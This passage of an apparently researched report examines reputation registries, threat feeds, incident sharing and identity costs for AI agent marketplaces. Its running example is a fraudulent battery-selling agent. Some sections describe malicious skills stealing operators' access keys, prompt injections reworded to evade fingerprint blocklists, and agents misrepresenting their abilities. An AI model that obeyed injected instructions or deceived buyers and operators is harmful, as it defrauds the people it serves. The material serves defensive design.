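The validation registry is for independent checks of an agent's work, such as repeating the task. It could be the most useful of the three for catching fraud, but nobody had deployed it on the main networks by May 2026.

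If the battery seller registered, the cheated firm could give it a zero and attach the test results, but buyers would have to work out for themselves which low scores mean fraud.

### What researchers found in the registries

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and rating on Ethereum and two compatible blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Base, from the standard's launch in late January and early February to 13 May 2026. They found 173,473 registered agents.

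| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Rated agents left with no feedback once flagged reviews are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
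| Rated agents that keep some feedback | 1,312 | 954 | 3,770 |

**Most registrations are empty or unused.** On Ethereum, 53% of agents had no link to a registration file, and nearly half of all agents came from bulk registrations. The percentages for valid files imply that only about 12,000 of the 173,473 agents, or 7%, listed any service. The study's abstract calls these services "live", but the test it describes only checks that the file lists one, so the number that work may be lower.

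**Most reviewers appear to be connected.** The researchers looked for Sybil identities, which are multiple identities controlled by one party. Every new address on these blockchains needs some money to pay transaction fees, so they traced who first funded each reviewer and grouped reviewers with a common source. Strangers who withdraw money from the same exchange can also share a source, so this alone doesn't prove coordination. But reviewers in the largest groups also went through many agents in turn, giving the same scores with the same labels, which looks much more like a program than a set of customers.

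Once the flagged reviews are removed, 6,036 of the 34,461 rated agents (18%) still have some feedback, or about 3.5% of all registered agents. The share of rated agents with remaining feedback was highest on Ethereum, at 84%, but Ethereum had few ratings to begin with.

Among agents that still had some feedback after the flagged reviews were removed, the typical score fell by 11 points on Ethereum but rose by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. An agent therefore can't correct for the problem by subtracting a few points from every rating.

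**Hardly any ratings come with evidence of a transaction.** On each blockchain, 98.7% to 100% of ratings had neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. Some reviewers might have been real customers who didn't attach proof, so the researchers also checked payment records on Base. About 94% of reviewers there had never made the kind of payment agents normally use.

**The ratings don't share a scale.** Reviewers on Base used the rating field to record revenue as well as scores out of 100. Even among ratings labelled "review", some seem to use a five-point scale and others a hundred-point one. Because the standard accepts almost any number, one extreme value can also distort an average. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one more rating of about −155,000 would bring its average down to zero.

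Limiting scores to 100 wouldn't help much. Suppose the cheated firm gives the battery seller its only rating, a zero. The seller can't rate itself directly, but it can open new addresses and use them to submit nine perfect scores, which raise its average to 90. A rating on Base typically costs $0.0027 in fees, so the nine ratings cost about 2.4 cents, a little over 1% of the extra $2 the seller makes on each fraud.

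The standard does not guarantee that a plain average of ratings is reliable. Its built-in summary requires the agent to choose whose ratings to count, and its designers expect other services to filter out fake reviewers. An agent that counted only a few reviewers it already trusted could avoid most of these problems. But it would need a way to find such reviewers, and Xiong and colleagues report that the expected system for rating reviewers doesn't exist yet.

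### Growth since May

The registries have grown quickly since then. *Web3 × AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a survey since updated with new data, counted 530,266 registrations on 16 blockchains by 1 September 2026. The three blockchains in the May study had 455,748 of these, over two and a half times as many as in May.

On BNB Smart Chain, registrations more than tripled, from 90,145 to 324,450, but ratings barely changed, from 29,444 to 29,626. The two studies may count slightly differently, but that wouldn't explain such a large gap. Most new agents there have no reputation. Shen and colleagues suspect that many addresses registered a single agent in the hope of receiving free cryptocurrency.

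Across all 16 blockchains, 21,872 addresses submitted 505,567 pieces of feedback, an average of 23 each. A single address wrote all the feedback on the Gnosis blockchain, which an agent would miss if it checked only whether a seller had ratings.

There also isn't much trade to rate. Shen and colleagues examined one widely used payment route for agents on Base and found 432,913 payments totaling only $130,171. Monthly payments fell from 240,098 in March to 1,098 in August. Agents may pay in ways the study didn't cover, but if commerce between registered agents is this small, even honest reviewers would have little to report.

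### Proof of identity and evidence of conduct

Companies also run their own directories. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026) cites a March 2026 snapshot in which Agentverse, Fetch.ai's directory, had 36,338 agents, about 35% of the total. Four months earlier, Fetch.ai had said in a press release that its broader ecosystem had over 2 million agents. As with ERC-8004, a directory's size depends heavily on what counts as an agent, and it doesn't show how many of those agents are honest.

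Name services tie an agent to a readable name, much as a web certificate ties a server to a domain. For example, an ERC-8004 registration file can include a name from the Ethereum Name Service. If the battery seller's agent proves that it belongs to voltbarn.example, a buyer knows which domain it is dealing with, but not how the seller has treated other customers.

In June, 99.8% of ClawHub's listings named an owner, but fewer than 2% had a comment. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* notes that the twelve accounts behind the malicious skills looked just like any other new publisher's, because no marketplace ties publishing to a verified identity.

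Stronger identities would help mainly after somebody has done harm. Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose that agents dealing with critical infrastructure, such as power and water companies, carry a lasting credential that others can verify. Different companies could then recognise the same agent in their records and connect its actions.

### MoltThreats and PromptIntel

PromptIntel's *MoltThreats* is the nearest thing to a threat feed for agents. PromptIntel is a platform for sharing hostile prompts, and MoltThreats is a skill on ClawHub that lets agents report attacks and receive warnings. It covers malicious skills, tools and prompts, and has a category for fraud.

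If, for example, a weather skill tries to send an operator's access keys to an outside website, the operator's agent first downloads the current feed to check whether the attack is already listed. If it isn't, the agent drafts a report with a description, a severity, a confidence score, the indicators it found and a proposed rule. The operator must approve the report before the agent sends it. Each agent can send up to 20 reports a day.

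PromptIntel then merges duplicate reports. It requires several agents to observe the same behaviour, and considers how confident they were and how their reports were spread over time. Human maintainers verify the threat before adding it to the feed, so other agents never receive raw reports.

Subscribing agents download the feed every two days and copy the threats into a local file called SHIELD.md. They are supposed to check this file before they install a skill, use a tool, contact a website or read a secret. Depending on the rule, the agent should block the action, ask its operator or only log it. If the confidence score is below 0.85, the agent normally asks its operator, unless the rule is to block a critical threat. Entries have an expiry date and can be revoked, which is better than most of the public STIX data described earlier.

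This design is sensible in several ways, especially in having human review and an option to ask the operator. But some weaknesses are visible without any measurements.

With two days between updates, a new warning takes a day on average to reach an agent after publication. If attacks last a day on average and do harm at a steady rate, the feed can prevent at most about 43% of the harm, even if the maintainers publish every warning the moment an attack starts. For attacks that last 30 days on average, the limit is about 97%.

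Agents should keep at most 25 active threats in their working context, prioritising the most serious. If the feed had 1,000 threats, an agent that relied only on this context could recognise 2.5% of them. A separate program could check the full feed.

Two example rules in the documentation are broad enough to block legitimate use. One blocks all requests to webhook.site, which attackers use to collect stolen data but developers also use for testing. The other blocks any skill with "weather" in its name that requests credentials, although a legitimate weather skill may need a key for its data source. The second rule also joins its two conditions with "AND", but the rule format officially supports only "OR", so agents might interpret it differently.

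**Missed selective attacks.** A fraud aimed at one firm would never appear, because several agents have to see it.

PromptIntel encourages reports with a public leaderboard that ranks agents by their reputation for accurate reporting. This gives operators some reason to contribute, but perhaps not much if they care more about saving staff time than about their agent's ranking.

Companies can also load PromptIntel's collection of hostile prompts into their existing security systems. Filigran, which makes software for managing threat intelligence, offers a connector that turns each prompt into a STIX record of its text and an indicator for recognising it. The indicator matches only the exact text, so an attacker can avoid it by changing a word. Some prompts also come with a rule in the Nova format, which the connector imports as a second indicator.

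Two features of the conversion could mislead the recipient. The connector calculates each score from the threat's severity and users' ratings, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean anyone is certain. It also creates a sighting whenever a prompt has a Nova rule, even though a sighting in STIX normally means somebody encountered the threat.

PromptIntel's documentation for MoltThreats has no figures on how many attacks it catches, how quickly warnings appear, how often they are wrong or how many agents report. None of the studies discussed here tested MoltThreats.

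### Two proposals for sharing incidents

The proposed Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) would collect confidential reports from members about security incidents and near misses involving AI, notify affected organisations, analyse the causes and publish guidance. The Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of over 120 technology organisations that includes NVIDIA, announced it on 4 August 2026 (Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*). When Muncaster reported on it on 6 August, SAFE was a draft with an open request for proposals.

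SAFE would resemble an accident investigation service more than a blocklist. It might publish detection rules, but its main purpose is to find out why safeguards failed. Those findings could be more useful than a list of attackers when many attackers exploit the same weakness. One security executive quoted by Muncaster expects reports of near misses to be the most valuable, because companies almost never publish them. Near misses are also the easiest incidents to keep quiet, so SAFE may struggle, as older sharing groups have, to persuade members to contribute.

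In 2025, the US government's AI Action Plan proposed an ISAC for AI, led by the Department of Homeland Security, to share information about AI security threats across critical industries. It was still only a proposal in 2026, when Mittelsteadt and colleagues listed several likely problems. Its remit could be too broad and its funding uncertain, and companies may not want to give a government programme private data such as chat logs. A national centre would also have information on only part of an international threat. Mittelsteadt and colleagues would prefer a global exchange between AI companies, cloud providers and others, though they think the US centre could be a starting point.

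The government's plans have become less clear since then. In October 2026, President Trump announced a task force to coordinate federal work on AI security with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. Geller (2026) reports in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA has no visible role in it. CISA is part of Homeland Security, so this is a poor sign for the ISAC that the department was supposed to lead.

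### Which measurements exist

| System | Coverage | How current it is | False positives | Who contributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's scanners | 22% to 61% in a small test | Missing | 25% to 49% of flags in the same test | Three automated scanners |
| ERC-8004 | Missing | Missing | Missing | 21,872 addresses by September, many of them probably connected |
| Agentverse | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |
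| MoltThreats and PromptIntel | Missing | Only the two-day update interval | Missing | Missing |
| SAFE and the AI-ISAC | Nothing to measure yet | Nothing to measure yet | Nothing to measure yet | Nothing to measure yet |

Agentverse's gaps matter least, because it is a directory of agents and doesn't try to list hostile ones. The share of coordinated reviewers on ERC-8004 shows that its ratings are unreliable, but not how many dishonest agents have good scores or how many honest ones have bad scores. Working that out would require a separate list of agents caught cheating.

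Researchers also depend on what a registry makes public. While Xiong and Zhang were studying ClawHub, it stopped showing the text of users' comments, and the public archive of its skills became inaccessible. ERC-8004 is easier to study in this respect because its timestamped ratings stay on a public blockchain. Given a list of proven cheats, anyone could calculate how long each had kept a good score after its first fraud.

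## Can a listing hold when an agent can take a new name in seconds?

A blocklist entry stops a cheat only while the cheat keeps the listed name, address or wording. If a replacement costs almost nothing, the battery seller can register a new name and keep cheating. A listing therefore deters cheating only if replacing the listed item costs more than the cheat earns before the listing takes effect.

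### Why honest newcomers pay for cheap names

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) examines how people escape bad reputations online. On the auction site eBay, feedback followed users who changed their names, but anyone could register again with a new email address and no history. In another case, someone who claimed to be a 15-year-old girl deceived a support group for about 400 parents of premature babies. The group then began checking that its members were parents, and the suspicion put off some newcomers.

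Friedman and Resnick model this as a game that pairs players at random in each round. Two players who cooperate earn 1 each, and two who cheat earn nothing. If only one cheats, it earns 2 and its partner loses 1. After each round some players leave and new ones replace them. Everyone can see the history of every name, but not who is using the name.

In a repeated game with permanent names, players can sustain cooperation by treating newcomers well and punishing anyone who cheated in the previous round. This fails when players can change names freely, because a cheat can return under a new name and be treated as a newcomer.

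One way to restore cooperation is a rule that everyone starts cheating as soon as anyone does. Nobody then wants to cheat first, but a single malicious player or mistyped key would make the whole market start cheating.

A sturdier solution is for newcomers to "pay their dues". Established players cheat newcomers once, and newcomers accept this. A player who cheats an established partner earns 2 instead of 1, but must then start again under a new name. As a newcomer, it will probably lose 1 in a round where it would otherwise have earned at least 1, so cheating gains it 1 and then loses it about 2.

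This solution lowers earnings even when everyone follows the rules. Suppose a tenth of the players in each round are newcomers, and newcomers cooperate with each other. Then 18% of pairs consist of a newcomer and an established player, and each of those pairs earns 1 in total instead of 2, so overall earnings fall by 9%.

Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large market with occasional mistakes or a few malicious players, no stable arrangement can achieve much more cooperation than this. Better rules for judging newcomers therefore can't remove the disadvantage honest newcomers face while names remain free. An honest battery shop that opens today is at a disadvantage because any new name might belong to a cheat.

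They discuss two ways to make names harder to replace. One is an entry fee, which allows others to trust newcomers but keeps out people who would gain little from taking part. The other is a certificate that doesn't reveal who someone is, from a provider that gives each person only one per market. Someone banned from one support group could then be banned from all related groups and remain anonymous. In a market of AI agents, the provider would have to issue certificates to operators rather than agents, because one operator can run thousands.

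### When a new name pays for itself

Let c be the cost of a new identity, g the gain from each victim and k the number of victims before a listing takes effect. Cheating pays when

k × g > c.

Suppose a name costs $1, each victim yields $5 and the listing takes effect after three victims. The cheat takes in $15 from each name. Cheating 1,000 victims requires 334 names, which cost $334 and bring in $5,000. Faster listing doesn't solve the problem, because the cheat still makes a profit of $4 per name even if the listing takes effect after the first victim. With three victims per name, cheating loses money only when a name costs more than $15.

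The number k includes everyone the cheat reaches while a report waits to be checked or agents use an old copy of the list. In the earlier example, one victim in ten reported the battery fraud, so the seller would cheat ten buyers on average before the first report. The seller makes $6 on each, so a name would have to cost over $60 to make the fraud unprofitable, even if listing were instant.

A lower price for a new name is enough to deter a seller that could make money honestly. The battery seller could earn $4 on each good battery, so cheating brings in only $2 more per sale. If it could cheat ten buyers under each name, it would earn more by selling honestly once a name cost more than $20. A seller with nothing honest to sell would keep cheating until a name cost $60.

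Names currently cost far less than either figure. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) describes a payment system for AI agents in which registering an agent costs roughly 3 to 13 cents in Ethereum fees. At those prices, one $6 battery fraud would pay for at least 48 registrations.

But the registration fee is only part of c. A cheat that changes names also loses any deposit and whatever trade its old name attracted, so an established name can be expensive to abandon even if a new one is almost free.

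### When a good reputation makes cheating more tempting

*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent whose reputation consists of its score and the length of its record. Improving either brings in more trade. In each period the agent can work honestly for a fee, or steal part of the money customers entrusted to it and start again with almost no reputation.

A better reputation increases both the future fees the agent would lose by cheating and the amount it could steal today. If reputations change slowly and the agent has no deposit at stake, temptation grows with reputation when

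θ > f / (1 − β).

Here θ is the share of its trade that the agent can steal and f is its fee as a share of that trade. The discount factor β is the value the agent places today on a dollar it will earn next period. The right-hand side is the present value of all future fees on each dollar of trade.

In most of their simulations, Gatta and colleagues let the agent steal 70% of its trade or earn a 6% fee. With $1,000 of trade per period, it could steal $700 or keep earning $60 a period. If β is 0.9, the future fees are worth $600, so every extra customer makes stealing more tempting. If β is 0.95, they are worth $1,200, and extra customers give the agent more reason to stay honest.

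A purchasing agent shouldn't treat a high score as permission to place an unlimited order, because a seller could build a good record on small sales and then disappear with the payment for a large one.

Gatta and colleagues also find that cheating is generally worthwhile in fewer situations when the cheater has to start again under a new name than when it keeps its old name with a lower score. This supports blocklists, because a listing that makes an established name useless punishes the cheater even if new names are free. Listing a throwaway name does little, because its user has no honest trade under that name to lose.

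The study is purely theoretical, and two of its assumptions favour reputation systems. In the model, cheating always damages the agent's reputation, whereas many buyers of poor batteries never notice the fraud. The model also follows one identity at a time, so it leaves out an operator who runs 100 names and discards them one by one.

### Which details are worth listing

Security specialists have a similar ranking for signs of cyberattack. According to Cymulate's *Frequently Asked Questions*, David Bianco developed the "Pyramid of Pain" in 2013 to show how much trouble blocking each kind of sign causes attackers. Blocking file fingerprints causes the least trouble, and the trouble increases with internet addresses, domains, traces left on machines and networks, the attacker's tools and, finally, the attacker's methods.

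*A Framework for Cyber Threat Hunting Part 1*, published by Sqrrl, where Bianco worked, explains that the ranking also reflects how much work each type of entry takes for defenders. Fingerprints and internet addresses are easy to collect and load into security software, while attackers' methods are hard to identify. So the entries that are easiest to share are also the easiest to evade.

The table applies the same reasoning to a registry for AI agents. The costs are rough and vary between countries and services.

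| What to list | Cost of changing it | Who else shares it | How an agent would check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact wording | Practically nothing | Anyone who copies or quotes the text | Compare its fingerprint with the list |
| Agent's name | Seconds and a few cents on an open registry | Usually nobody, unless the name changes hands | Ask for a signature that proves control of the name |
| Payment address | Practically nothing for a cryptocurrency wallet, but an identity check for a bank account | Other customers, if it belongs to an exchange or payment company | Read it in the payment request |
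| Web domain | Minutes and usually a few dollars | Every shop on a marketplace's domain | Check the site's certificate and the domain's age |
| Responsible operator | A new company or a borrowed identity | All the operator's other agents | Verify a credential from someone who checked the operator |
| Pattern of behaviour | A different way of cheating | Honest parties that behave similarly | Assess the offer, terms and delivery |

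**Payment addresses** can be useful entries because a seller has to collect its money somewhere, but a bank account is harder to replace than a cryptocurrency wallet. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* points out that people can create cryptocurrency accounts without registration or identification. The battery seller could therefore give every buyer a new wallet, and a list of its old wallets would not identify it in the next sale.

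**Domains** cost more than wallets, but not enough to deter a profitable fraud. Flashpoint's *The Pyramid of Pain and Cyber Threat Intelligence* notes that attackers often generate new domains automatically. If a domain costs $10 and the battery seller cheats ten buyers before each domain is listed, it still makes $50 on each.

**Listing the operator** makes evasion much more expensive. If setting up a new company costs $300, this would stop the battery fraud, which earns $60 per name, but not a fraud that takes $1,000 from each of ten buyers. It would also block innocent agents. If one of a firm's 500 agents is hijacked, listing the firm blocks the other 499 too.

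**Exact wording** is the weakest entry because an attacker can rewrite a prompt injection without changing what it does. If ten words in an instruction can each take three forms, the instruction has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, versions. All of them could hijack the same agent, but each has a different fingerprint. An attacker could have a language model write a new version for every visitor.

A maintainer can ignore capitals, spaces and punctuation when comparing texts, which catches trivial changes but not synonyms. To catch synonyms, the registry needs a program that evaluates meaning, which will also make mistakes. Even the search for known phrases by Khodayari and colleagues turned up mostly harmless text in the web archive.

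A listing that describes a pattern of behaviour still works after an attacker rewords the message or changes its name. For example, a purchasing agent could refuse any instruction on a web page to redirect its payment. The attacker would then need another way to get the money. But the rule also affects honest sellers that have changed banks, so the agent should ask its operator before refusing a familiar supplier.

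A registry can make it harder for a listed seller to return under a new name by linking the seller's name, domain, bank account and suppliers, since the seller then has to replace all of them to avoid recognition. The maintainer must then make sure that an honest shop isn't listed just because it shares a supplier with a listed seller.

### How mail tied messages to domains

Email spammers could use other people's names as well as invent new ones, because the basic mail protocol lets a sender put any address in the "From" line. If a blocklist maintainer listed a forged domain, the listing would hurt the domain's real owner while the spammer switched to another.

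Policy lists listed addresses that should never send mail directly, but they couldn't show whether a permitted server was entitled to use a particular domain. Mail operators added three standards to check that.

Sender Policy Framework (SPF) lets a domain's owner list in DNS the servers that may send its mail. The receiver checks whether the connecting server is on the list. SPF applies to the return address used during delivery, which can differ from the "From" address the reader sees.

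With DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), the sending server signs a message with a private key, and the receiver checks the signature with a public key from the domain's DNS records. A valid signature shows that the domain takes responsibility for the message and that nobody has changed the signed parts since.

DMARC connects these checks to the visible sender. A message passes DMARC if it passes SPF or DKIM for a domain that matches the one in the "From" line. The domain's owner can publish a request that receivers quarantine or reject messages that fail.

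Suppose the battery seller sets up all three for voltbarn.example. Messages that a forger sends under that domain from another server will fail DMARC, but the seller's own messages will pass, including those that advertise worn batteries as new. Messages from someone who hijacks the seller's mail account will pass too. Messages from voltbam.example, a different domain that looks almost the same, will also pass if its owner sets up the standards correctly.

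Authentication therefore prevents a spammer from using someone else's domain, but not from registering a new one and authenticating it within minutes. Xiong and colleagues make the same point about website certificates, which authenticate "domains, not conduct".

It is still useful, because a receiver can judge a domain by its own mail and not by forgeries. Domain owners then have more reason to protect their reputation, and a listing is more likely to identify the right party. But receivers remain wary of domains without a history, so legitimate companies often send little mail from a new domain at first and gradually increase the volume. This is a mild form of the dues that Friedman and Resnick describe.

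Honest senders can also fail the checks. A forwarded message may fail SPF because the forwarding server isn't on the domain's list, and a mailing list can break a DKIM signature by adding a footer. An agent registry is likely to have similar problems when honest agents act through intermediaries.

### Proof of payment and limits on reviewers

Fake ratings can make a new name look established, which makes a listed name easier to replace. Ratings on ERC-8004 are especially cheap to fake. Xiong and colleagues calculate that a single perfect rating would raise the median rated agent's average to at least 90 out of 100 on all three blockchains they studied. On Base, the median agent has received $0.70 in payments, about 259 times the typical cost of such a rating.

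They recommend that every rating refer to a payment or task that others can verify. This would stop people from rating sellers they have never dealt with. It would be a drastic change, because hardly any ratings come with such proof now.

Proof of payment is also easy to fake if the same party controls both buyer and seller. The battery seller could pay itself $10 from another wallet, leave a perfect rating and send the money back, losing only the transaction fees. If a marketplace took a 3% commission, nine fake sales of $10 would also cost $2.70 in commission, but the seller would recover that from its first $6 fraud.

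Xiong and colleagues also suggest using a median or trimmed average instead of a plain average. A cheat needs about half of the ratings to control a median. That is good protection for a seller with 1,000 genuine ratings, but not for a new seller with two.

Xiong and colleagues also propose limiting the influence of each person or funding source, rather than each address. One reviewer on Base rated the same agent 1,181 times, and a limit would make those ratings count much less. But two honest buyers who withdrew money from the same exchange might have to share one vote. The researchers haven't tested any of these changes.

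Requiring proof of payment is a fairly small burden on honest newcomers. They need a paying customer before they can get their first rating, and the customer may have to reveal the purchase.

### Limits on how much trust can carry

AgentValve limits how much money buyers can put at risk. Each agent has a monetary limit on how far it trusts particular other agents, and it can also pay a stranger through a chain of these limits. If A trusts B for $10 and B trusts C for $10, A can pay C up to $10.

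The system reserves that amount along the chain until A gives feedback. If A is satisfied, the system releases the reserved amount and A gains a direct link to C worth what A paid. If A reports a bad deal, the system permanently reduces the limits along the chain.

Creating more identities doesn't help the cheat, because honest agents' money can reach the cheat's group only through their links to it. If those links total $20, the group can put at most $20 of honest money at risk at any one time, whether it has four identities or 10,000. Zhang and colleagues prove this and confirm it in simulations with up to 10,000 fake identities. In two simpler schemes based on overall ratings, the money at risk grew in proportion to the number of identities. This comparison adds little to the proof, because the researchers designed both schemes to allow more spending as positive ratings accumulated.

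A new seller can get its first link by paying the system a non-refundable fee. A $5 fee buys a $5 link from one of several founding agents that everyone has to trust. If the seller immediately steals $5, it only breaks even. This addresses the problem of cheap names because the cost of a new identity rises with the amount the seller can steal.

But a seller that trades honestly for a while gains more links and can then steal more than it paid. Malicious buyers can also destroy trust between honest agents by filing false complaints, although AgentValve limits this damage to a fixed multiple of what the buyers pay honest sellers. They can tie up honest agents' limits too, by withholding feedback until the deadline.

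The limit also caps losses at any one moment, not total losses over time, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. If a buyer doesn't complain before the deadline, the system makes the reserved trust available again. Buyers may take weeks to notice the battery fraud, so the seller could use the same $20 of trust repeatedly.

The main drawback for honest agents is that many payments fail. Zhang and colleagues built a network of 1,055 agents from about six months of Ethereum transactions and tried to route 100 payments. For 44 of them, no route had enough trust to carry the payment. Even with the loosest limits on routes, only 50 payments succeeded. In a denser simulated network of 8,192 agents, all the payments succeeded under the same limits. AgentValve might therefore work well in a mature market, but in a young one, newcomers with few links would probably suffer most.

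### Deposits, held payments and validation

A deposit adds to the cost of abandoning a name. If a cheat forfeits a deposit D when caught, cheating pays only when

k × g > c + D.

If a name costs $1 and a cheating agent gains $5 from each of three victims, a deposit of more than $14 makes cheating unprofitable. Deposits greatly reduced counterfeit sales in a market simulated by Lei and colleagues, which is better evidence than most of these proposals have.

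A fixed deposit stops working if the cheat finds more victims before anyone notices. In this example, 500 victims would bring in $2,500, far more than the $14 deposit. Gatta and colleagues therefore consider a deposit that grows with the agent's trade. Their formula implies that a deposit of about 14% of trade stops the temptation to cheat from growing with reputation, assuming a 70% theft share, a 6% fee, β of 0.9 and a 3% cost per period for tying up the money. They also find that larger deposits can lead honest agents to spend less on quality, because each sale becomes less profitable.

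A registry could instead limit a seller's untested sales to the size of its deposit. A seller with $100 on deposit could have only $100 of batteries waiting for buyers to test, so the deposit would cover every loss. The registry would have to hold the deposit until buyers finished testing, or the seller could withdraw it and vanish. Honest newcomers would eventually get the deposit back, unlike an entry fee, but they would need the money before their first sale, and a seller of expensive goods might need $10,000.

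Holding the payment until the work is evaluated reduces g instead of raising c. Gatta and colleagues describe ERC-8183, a draft Ethereum standard from February 2026 in which a buyer funds a task and an evaluator decides whether to pay the seller or refund the buyer. If the evaluator is honest and competent, the battery seller earns nothing from a fraud under any name. Newcomers must wait for their money and may have to help pay for the evaluation. The buyer also has to trust the evaluator, who could collude with the seller.

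Independent validation could catch bad work from sellers with no history. A validator might repeat a calculation or check a cryptographic proof that a program ran correctly. ERC-8004's validation registry had not been deployed as of May, so it offers no evidence of whether this works. Validation works much better for computation than for physical goods. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* explains that a trusted program can prove it fetched data from a particular website, but not that the data is true. Such a program could prove that the shop described the battery as new, but someone would still have to test the battery. If validators charge a fixed fee, small new sellers pay the most per sale.

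### Revocation and allowlists

Revocation deals with identities that were once trustworthy but no longer are. *AgentHub* (Pautsch, Läufer and colleagues, 2025) describes a registry that keeps a permanent log of each agent version's status, with a time and reason for every change. By default, the registry must not return a revoked version when another agent asks for the current one.

This would help most with hijacked or faulty agents, whose operators want to repair them and keep the name. It does not stop a cheat from registering again. It hardly burdens honest newcomers, unless somebody revokes them by mistake.

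Pautsch and colleagues have tested only how well the system finds suitable agents, using eight agents and 24 requests. A text search put the right agent first 83% of the time. When the system also interviewed the best candidates, the figure fell to 74% and each search took about 101 seconds. They noticed that agents sometimes misrepresented their abilities, which is a good reason not to rely on an agent's answers about itself. They planned, but had not yet run, tests of how quickly revocations spread and whether attackers can get around the safeguards.

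An allowlist is the most direct answer to names that are easy to create, because a new name gets no business until someone approves it, however many names a cheat creates. Honest newcomers are also shut out until they pass the checks, which may let established sellers charge more.

A cheat can still get onto an allowlist by trading honestly for a while, or by buying an approved identity. ERC-8004 identities are transferable, and feedback is tied to the agent's number, not to its owner. The standard clears the recorded payment address when an identity is transferred, and a registry could treat that as a signal to suspend approval and check the new owner.

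An operator could soften the exclusion by allowing small orders from unapproved sellers. But separate limits for each buyer aren't enough, because if 500 buyers will each risk $5 on a stranger, a seller can still earn $2,500 with a $1 name. The limit has to cover all buyers together, and it should rise only after they have tested what they bought.
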